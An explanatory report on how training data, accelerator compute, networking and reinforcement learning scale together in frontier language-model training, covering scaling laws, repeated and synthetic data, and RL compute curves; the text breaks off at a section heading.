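# Data, compute, networking and reinforcement learning: how they scale together and which one limits AI progress

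## What a large training run uses, and what it means for one input to be the limit

Developers build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, by scaling up four inputs together: training data, computing chips, the networks that join the chips, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. Training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. The four inputs grow at different speeds, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. People disagree about which input limits progress most, partly because they mean different things by the question.

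### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, in practice a long chain of matrix multiplications. The numbers in the matrices are its parameters, and training finds good values for them. Text enters the model as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Meta's account of one large model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token covers about four characters of English on average.

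In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The lower the probability it gave the token that actually followed, the higher the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss over trillions of tokens. About half of Meta's text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was code and multilingual text.

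Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task, such as a math problem or a programming job, and a program scores the attempt by checking the answer or running tests on the code. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An RL environment is a set of tasks with the tools and automatic scoring needed to train on them. Meta trained Llama 3 without RL, choosing simpler tuning methods because, in its view, RL algorithms tended to be less stable and harder to scale.

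### What the hardware does in one training step

In each step of pre-training, the chips process a batch of tokens (16 million for the largest Llama 3 model), compute the loss, calculate which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and then update all the parameters at once.

Accelerators, chips built for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, do the arithmetic. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025) by engineers at Google DeepMind, describes a TPU as a core that specialises in multiplying matrices, attached to a stack of fast memory. This stack, called high-bandwidth memory, holds the parameters and feeds them to the core.

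Memory speed can limit how fast a chip computes. Another chapter, *All About Rooflines*, gives the figures for Nvidia's H100: about 1e15 floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) per second, against 3.35 terabytes per second from memory. The chip can therefore do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A parameter in the usual format fills two bytes and needs two operations for each token, so the chip must use every parameter it fetches on about 300 tokens to avoid waiting for memory. Pre-training meets this condition easily because the batches are large. Inference, which means running a model to produce output, meets it less easily. The model writes one token at a time and needs all the parameters again for each one, so memory limits the speed unless the chip is working on hundreds of texts at once. RL involves a lot of inference, since every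 rollout is a text that the model has to write.

A large training run needs an interconnect, the links and switches between accelerators, because no single chip can hold a large model. The parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model take up 800 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and training also stores several more numbers for each parameter. However engineers divide the work, the chips have to exchange partial results within each step and synchronize the parameter changes at the end of it. The speed of these exchanges depends on each link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second, and its latency, the time one message takes to arrive. Meta's cluster had links of 400 gigabits per second between its servers, nearly 70 times slower than an H100's own memory.

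Chips can usually compute and move data at the same time, so a step takes at least as long as the slower of the two and at most as long as both added together. Utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed that a run achieves, and Meta reached 38 to 43%. *How to Scale Your Model* notes in its introduction that a chip may run at only a tenth of its maximum speed when it is held up by moving parameters around in memory.

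### How much compute a run needs

A simple rule gives the compute for pre-training:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or about four per parameter.

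Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text needs 6 × 4e11 × 1.5e13 = 3.6e25 FLOP. If 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, run at 40% utilisation, they deliver 6.4e18 FLOP per second in total, and the run takes 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days. With batches of 16 million tokens, the run has about 940,000 steps of six seconds each. This example is a rounded version of the training run for the largest Llama 3 model, which had 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens, 3.8e25 FLOP and up to 16,000 H100s.

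The same compute budget could also train a larger model on less text, or a smaller one on more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) treat the budget as fixed by the number of accelerators and the time available, and look for the compute-optimal split between model size and data, meaning the one that gives the lowest loss.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the compute for the models in question. For the largest Llama 3 model, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues adds about 4% to the compute when the model works on stretches of 8,000 tokens, but about two thirds at 128,000, so the rule understates the compute needed for very long texts. In a mixture-of-experts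 model, where only part of the network works on any one token, the rule counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3e24 FLOP, less than a twenty-fifth of the compute in the example, although all 400 billion parameters still have to be held in memory.

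The multiplier is different for RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for generating each rollout token and six for training on it, plus two more if the method compares the model with a second copy. RL compute is therefore 8 or 10 × parameters × rollout tokens. If the example model trained on a trillion rollout tokens, it would use 3.2e24 FLOP at the lower multiplier, about 9% of the pre-training compute. The time would not fall in proportion. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training but only 5 to 20% for RL, and its appendix uses even lower figures. At 10% utilisation, the RL stage would occupy the 16,000 chips for 23 days. These percentages are assumptions rather than measurements, but they have a sound basis, which is that RL involves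 a large share of inference.

Adding chips eventually stops shortening a run in proportion. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. If training time fell in proportion, the example run would take 17 hours there. But with the batch unchanged, each chip would have about a ninetieth of the work per step and would spend most of its time communicating. Keeping the work per chip the same would require a batch of 1.5 billion tokens, which is far above the critical batch size. Beyond that size, more data per step brings little further benefit, because the extra tokens mostly lead to the same update to the model. Kaplan and colleagues put the ideal batch at one to two million tokens by the end of training, for the largest models they could train. Meta later used 16 million, but that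 is still only about a hundredth of 1.5 billion.

### Binding constraints, substitutes and complements

The binding constraint is the input for which a small percentage increase would advance progress most, with the others held fixed. The comparison uses equal percentage increases because chips and tokens have no common unit. A developer deciding what to buy would instead compare gains per dollar, which could give a different answer. An input can be essential without being the binding constraint. A language model can't be trained without text, but a developer that already has more text than its chips can process would gain little from another trillion tokens.

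How sharply a constraint binds depends on whether other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common form for two inputs K and L, with equal weights, is

output = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. Below 1 they are complements. Suppose both inputs, and so output, start at 1, and only K grows:

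| σ | Relation between the inputs | Output when K is 10 | Output when K is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | perfect complements | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | complements | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | dividing line | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | substitutes | 4.3 | 266 |

When the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, output can never exceed 2 if L stays fixed, however large K becomes. At K = 10, 1% more L raises output by 0.9%, while 1% more K raises it by only 0.1%, so L is the limiting input. When σ is 2, 1% more K still raises output by about 0.8%, so L is not the limiting input even though it is scarcer.

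Arithmetic speed and data movement within a training step are close to perfect complements. Suppose the arithmetic takes five seconds and the data movement, which happens at the same time, takes four. Doubling the chips' speed cuts the step from five seconds to four, and doubling it again saves no more time. Model size and training data can substitute for each other more easily, but Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when either grew while the other was held fixed.

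The value of σ for research itself is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far researchers' work can replace computing power in algorithmic progress, which means reaching the same capability with less compute through better methods or data. They used figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the firms used far more of it per employee. This gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and researchers' work strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close to the size of the latest models instead of raw compute. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimate fell to about zero, which would make the two near-perfect complements. The data are too limited to show which estimate is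 right, because there are only 27 observations and research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute throughout. The result depends on whether compute is measured as raw computing power or as the number of near-frontier experiments, and the same problem affects other claims that compute is or is not the bottleneck.

### One run, one company, the whole industry

The limit on AI progress can be different for a single training run, a company and the industry. In a single run, the chips, network and data set are fixed, and the limit is whichever of them slows each training step the most or runs out first.

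A company has to divide its resources among many uses. The example run takes about 25 million chip-hours, or roughly $37 million to $75 million at the rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour that Epoch AI assumes. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but the same analysis attributes only about 10% of that to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final training runs made up 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. So a company may have ample chips for its next large run and still lack compute for the experiments needed to design it. It may also be short of researchers or money, although Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

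A company can also gain compute by taking capacity from others, but the industry as a whole cannot. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled. When Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, some 300,000 H100-equivalents, it eased its own shortage without increasing the world's supply. If the two leading developers together held a fifth of world compute and kept growing fourfold a year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the output of chips and data centres allowed.

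The period matters for the same reason. Over a few weeks, a developer can change little except its software and how it allocates its chips. Over a year, it can rent more chips if they have already been built. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of next year's capacity depends on decisions already made. Over a decade, manufacturers can add factories and power stations, and engineers can redesign training to need less of whatever is scarce, so inputs that are complements this year may become partial substitutes. But inputs also grow at different rates. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute, and a gap that large reduces developers' options a little more each year, even if nobody notices a shortage today.

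### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments show cause and effect most clearly, because researchers change one input and hold the rest fixed, but they use small models. The largest of Meta's experiments for Llama 3 used 1e22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the compute in the final run. Engineering calculations based on the speeds of chips and links can give an upper limit on the size of a run, given assumptions about how engineers divide the work. Developers' reports of real runs show what went wrong at full scale, though developers choose what to publish. Statistical studies cover many models over many years, but the inputs mostly grew together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. Supply figures show how much of an input exists and how soon more can arrive, but not how much progress it would bring. Export controls on advanced chips have created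 a natural comparison between developers with more and less compute, although those developers also differ in other ways. Forecasts and developers' statements cover the future and sometimes draw on private knowledge, but they are the hardest evidence to check, and many of the people who make them have a commercial interest in the subject.

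## Pre-training experiments: how compute and data trade off

Two research groups trained many models of different sizes to find the compute-optimal split between model size and data, and they reached different conclusions.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, so each doubling of an input cut the loss by a constant percentage (about 5% for model size, when text was plentiful). They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The large models of the next two years fitted this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

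In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. At each budget, the smallest models had too few parameters, the largest were trained on too little text, and the best was in between. As the budget rose, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so ten times the compute called for roughly three times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

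Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which normally falls during a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for all their models, so a loss they recorded partway through a run was higher than it would have been if they had planned to end the run there. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to the small size of Kaplan and colleagues' models and to their leaving the embeddings out of the parameter count. The embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, hold a large share of a small model's parameters.

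### The loss formula and the compute-optimal split

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the data set become, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training on limited data.

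The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although the other two methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used gave about 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants too coarsely. The new fit also gave about 20 tokens per parameter, so the practical advice survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in several ways and again confirmed the advice. With the corrected constants, the formula is

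L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The compute-optimal split follows from this formula and the rule that compute C = 6ND. Suppose a developer uses 1% more parameters and 1% fewer tokens, which leaves compute unchanged. The model-size term shrinks by α% of its value and the data term grows by β% of its value. At the best split these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

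N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The corrected constants give a = 0.51 and b = 0.49, each with a standard error of about 0.02. Both exponents are close to one half, so model size and data should each grow roughly as the square root of compute.

For the example run of 3.6e25 FLOP, the formula gives a best split of about 600 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The example uses 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, but its predicted loss is only 0.001 higher because the loss changes very little near the best split. Developers take advantage of this by training smaller models on more text, since smaller models cost less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Some developers use 2,000 tokens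 per parameter, which takes far more text than the formula's best split.

With 100 times the compute, a developer who kept the example's ratio would train 4 trillion parameters on 150 trillion tokens, ten times as many as before. The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues would give only about 52 trillion tokens and a model of 11.5 trillion parameters. Whether 150 trillion tokens of usable text exist is a question of supply, but the formula can also estimate the cost of not having them:

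| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example run | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| 100 times the compute, split evenly | 4 trillion | 150 trillion | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| 100 times the compute, same text | 40 trillion | 15 trillion | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.041 |

If the developer has no more text and puts all the new compute into a larger model, it still gets about five sixths of the improvement. But data is then the binding constraint, because 1% more tokens would lower the loss nearly four times as much as 1% more parameters. No further increase in model size could bring the total below 0.032. The model would also have 40 trillion parameters, so it would be very expensive to run.

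These figures probably understate the harm from scarce text. The formula adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that a shortage of text harms small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with data sets of 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the harm grew with model size. Model size and data are therefore stronger complements than the formula implies, at least when a developer trains repeatedly on a small data set.

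### Training on the same text more than once

A developer that runs out of new text can train on the old text again. Each pass is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens in total, and varied the share of those tokens that were new. Training for up to four epochs worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. (Half a percent would matter more at the frontier, since the hundredfold increase in compute in the table lowers the total loss by only 2.2%.) Further epochs helped less, and returns fell off sharply after about 16.

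Muennighoff and colleagues summarised this with a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. With U unique tokens and R epochs,

effective data = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))]

Training for ten epochs on 15 trillion tokens would be about as useful as training once on 117 trillion new tokens, which is most of the 150 trillion in the example. More epochs could never raise that equivalent above 240 trillion.

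This formula never allows an extra epoch to do harm, whereas real models can overfit, meaning that they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting new text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this themselves in runs with many epochs, such as 44. Two studies from 2026 measured it more closely. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They kept the Chinchilla formula and added a penalty for repetition, which in its simplest form is proportional to (R − 1) × N/U. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found nearly the same relationship in models of 23 to 361 million parameters:

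extra loss ≈ 0.02 × [(R − 1) × N/U]^1.07 bits per byte of text

The penalty therefore grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token, which is why large models tolerate less repetition on a fixed data set. With one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for a model with 2 billion.

Chai and Xiong also measured the value of repeated tokens directly by comparing each run with runs of the same model on new text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, which is about six epochs at the example's 37.5 tokens per parameter. Ten epochs of 15 trillion tokens would then be worth less than 83 trillion new ones, well below the 117 trillion from the older formula. Both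 figures are large extrapolations. The model in the example is about 1,100 times the size of the largest one in Chai and Xiong's main experiment.

How a developer spaces the repeats also affects the loss. When Chai and Xiong trained on each portion of the data several times in a row before moving to the next, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats over the whole run.

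Researchers disagree about how to use extra compute when the amount of text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues advised adding epochs slightly faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues advised the opposite at high compute. Lovelace and colleagues tested both recommendations with 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP. The older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which had a perplexity of 19.3. Their own formula gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, which had a perplexity of 17.7. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and lower is better.) This is good evidence for larger models at this scale, because they trained both models instead of only comparing the formulas with old results.

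Chai and Xiong found it best to increase model size and the number of epochs together, but only up to a point. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formulas put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and more compute made the model worse however they divided it. That run takes about 40 times the compute of the best single-epoch run on the same text. If the same multiple held for frontier models, repeating text could make use of a little over two years of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year. After that, the supply of text would be a hard limit. However, Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe, and other experiments show that the limit depends heavily on the recipe.

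### Using more compute to learn more from the same text

Regularisation methods discourage a model from memorising its training data. The most common is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual settings, larger models eventually got worse: one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs for each. When they also tuned the weight decay, the loss kept falling up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they tried. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. Lovelace and colleagues also found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength reduced the overfitting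 penalty in their models by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues then trained ensembles, groups of models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. An ensemble predicts the next token by averaging its members' predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model learns different patterns from the same text.

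Together, these methods would match the usual recipe with an estimated 5.17 times less data if infinitely many models of infinite size were used. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and needed 3.75 times less data than the usual recipe. The best single model needed 2.09 times less. Experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar gains, and the fitted curves suggest that the gains would continue with larger data sets.

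This kind of data efficiency takes a lot of compute. The five models had 7 billion parameters in total, or 35 for every unique token, while the example run has 37.5 tokens for every parameter. An ensemble with the same ratio for 15 trillion tokens would have 525 trillion parameters. One epoch would take 4.7e28 FLOP, about 1,300 times the compute of the example run, and the ensembles in the experiment trained for several epochs. Training compute would take more than four years to increase that much, even if it grew fivefold a year. So compute can replace some of the missing text, but a developer that relies on this will run short of compute again long before it reaches the method's limit.

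Distillation, which trains one model on the output of others, can reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original data. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

They also report a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency for mathematical text. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of such text. An ensemble of eight of the resulting models averaged 40.6% on three math tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens. But they had also improved the settings for the smaller data set, and smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, so a fairer comparison would probably show a smaller gain.

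Xu and colleagues found that diffusion language models' reported advantage on scarce text came mostly from poor settings for the ordinary models they were compared with. Diffusion models learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. At the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the loss was 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. Masking still helped a little, as training ordinary models on both a clean and a partly masked copy of each text gave a gain equivalent to having 1.3 times as much data, on top of the gain from strong weight decay.

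### Synthetic text

Developers can also have a language model write new training text, most simply by rephrasing existing documents. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), the same Stanford group again started with 200 million tokens of web text and had Llama 3.1 8B, another Meta model, rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mix of original and rewritten text, and measured its loss on ordinary web text outside its training data.

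Rephrasing helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real data, and the benefit levelled off at around 32 versions of each document. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised this figure to 1.64. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted short explanations of how each piece leads to the next, which raised it to 1.80. The benefit showed less sign of levelling off with both kinds of long document.

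The model that wrote the text had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge it brought in. A frontier developer has no stronger model to supply such knowledge. Kim and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out this explanation, but they argue that it doesn't account for the whole gain. Their 2025 experiments support this. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it write text, and trained a new model of the same size on that text together with the original data. The new model did clearly better than the first, although no outside knowledge had been added. However, this gain did not add to the gain from ensembles, while the gain from rephrasing did.

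*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports larger experiments on synthetic text. It compares different instructions, writing models and source texts by training a model on 21 billion tokens for each combination, then uses the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a data set of 486 billion tokens. This shows that developers can produce synthetic text in large quantities, but FinePhrase contains only about 3% as much text as the example run uses.

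### Small models, and what a lower loss is worth

The studies of data efficiency used far less text than frontier training runs do. The largest data set Kim and colleagues used in 2025 had 1.6 billion unique tokens, about 9,000 times fewer than the 15 trillion in the example. They based their estimate that the gains persist on four data sets that differ only eightfold in size. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than their formula predicts, which would mean that large runs need even more text.

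Each of these experiments also uses text from one source or a fixed mixture, while a developer can change the mixture. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of an 84-billion-token data set with Python code and found no decline on tests of natural language. On two of the tests, one of which involved reasoning, scores jumped as soon as they added code. They compared test scores rather than losses because losses on different kinds of text are not comparable.

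The larger difficulty is that loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is. In the table above, 100 times the compute reduces the loss from 1.893 to 1.851, which means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 15.1% to 15.7%. The formula doesn't predict whether that change would be barely noticeable or would let the model do work it couldn't do before. Most tokens are easy to predict or depend on chance, so a few difficult steps in a proof or a program hardly affect the average loss.

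Lower loss usually comes with better test scores. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and worse on four. But the size of the improvement is hard to predict. In Xu and colleagues' largest model, masking lowered the loss by 0.03. The score rose by 10.2 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and by 2.2 points on SciQ, a test of school science. Two of the eight measures did not improve. Kim and colleagues used similarly simple tests, because models this small cannot do the harder tasks on which frontier models are now compared. Developers train models for many of those tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task itself.

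## Reinforcement learning experiments: what more compute buys

In RL experiments, researchers measure the share of tasks a model solves, which reflects usefulness more directly than average loss on text does. But the evidence is newer and more limited than for pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the first large systematic study of how results improve with RL compute. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, which is only about a sixtieth of the chip-hours in the 400-billion-parameter example run, though on newer chips.

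### One step of reinforcement learning

In the standard setup, an 8-billion-parameter model receives 48 math problems and writes 16 rollouts for each, 768 in total. A rollout can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 tokens of solution. A program checks the final answer and gives the rollout a score of +1 or −1.

The training software then compares each score with the average for the same problem. The difference is the rollout's advantage:

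advantage = score − average score of the 16 rollouts

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct. The average score is −0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one has −0.5. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage. If all 16 rollouts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

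The training chips then send the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts. A standard run used 80 Nvidia GB200 chips, 64 for generating rollouts and 16 for training. Generation takes only a quarter of the arithmetic but used four fifths of the chips. If both groups were equally busy, each generating chip did about a twelfth as many operations per second as each training chip, because memory speed limits inference much more than training.

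Rollouts also differ in length, so some chips finish early and can sit idle. Khatri and colleagues reduced this waste with a method called PipelineRL, in which the chips generating rollouts never stop. When new parameters arrive, the chips switch to them in the middle of a rollout. Some tokens therefore come from an older version of the model, up to eight updates behind, and the software corrects for this by comparing each token's probability under the two versions. The usual method alternates between generating and training. PipelineRL reached about the same final pass rate with less compute.

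### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 of their 53,000 math problems out of training and tested the model on them every 100 steps. They fitted the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, which the model approaches but never passes. C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. The share of the total gain depends only on the steepness and on how far the run is past its midpoint:

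| Compute relative to the midpoint | Share of total gain, steepness 1 | Share of total gain, steepness 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The standard math run had a steepness of 1.92. When the researchers trained a model on math and programming together, the programming curve had a steepness of only 1.09, so the middle column is also realistic. At a steepness of 1, once the run is well past its midpoint, ten times the compute removes about 90% of the remaining gap. In pre-training, it removes only about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so RL on a fixed model and fixed set of tasks gets close to its limit much sooner.

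Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extrapolating it to 100,000. The pass rate followed the prediction closely. The fitted values (a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70) imply that the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The test therefore confirmed that the curve levels off where expected, but it covered only about a twentieth of the gain. Their shorter runs, fitted up to 8,000 hours and extended to 16,000, tested a similarly flat stretch.

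The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula fitted to the data. When fitted to the same first half of the run, a power law, the usual choice in pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. Three repeats of the standard run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

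Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The generating and training chips run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even when their parameters are identical. The correction for outdated tokens uses these probabilities, and small errors in them distort the update. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer in more precise 32-bit numbers on both groups of chips, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. CISPO, a different formula for turning advantages into updates, also raised the ceiling substantially.

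These gains were not additive. The researchers combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the versions had about the same ceiling, including the one without the precision fix, and differed mainly in how fast they approached it. So each fix mattered most in an otherwise weak recipe, although the precision fix still helped when they trained a larger model. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, had mainly affected speed even in the earlier experiments.

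Larger changes to the run did raise the ceiling of the full recipe:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer rollouts and larger batches each needed more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint, so a developer who judged them by a short run would reject them. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, had the highest ceiling and overtook the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute. The two models also differ in their pre-training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of a better starting point.

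Compute is the main limit on progress early in an RL run, but not late in one. With the standard run's steepness, 1% more compute at the midpoint adds about 0.5% of the total gain. At ten times the midpoint, it adds about 0.02%, and the model, the length of its rollouts and the recipe matter far more. More compute can make results worse if the recipe is unstable. A version of DeepSeek's method broke down after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer. At the standard batch size, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% of rollouts were cut off this way.

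The curve describes performance only on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Scores on AIME 2024, a separate math competition, also rose with compute, but runs with small batches stopped improving on such outside tests while still improving on new problems like those in training.

### Dividing compute among rollouts, tasks and updates

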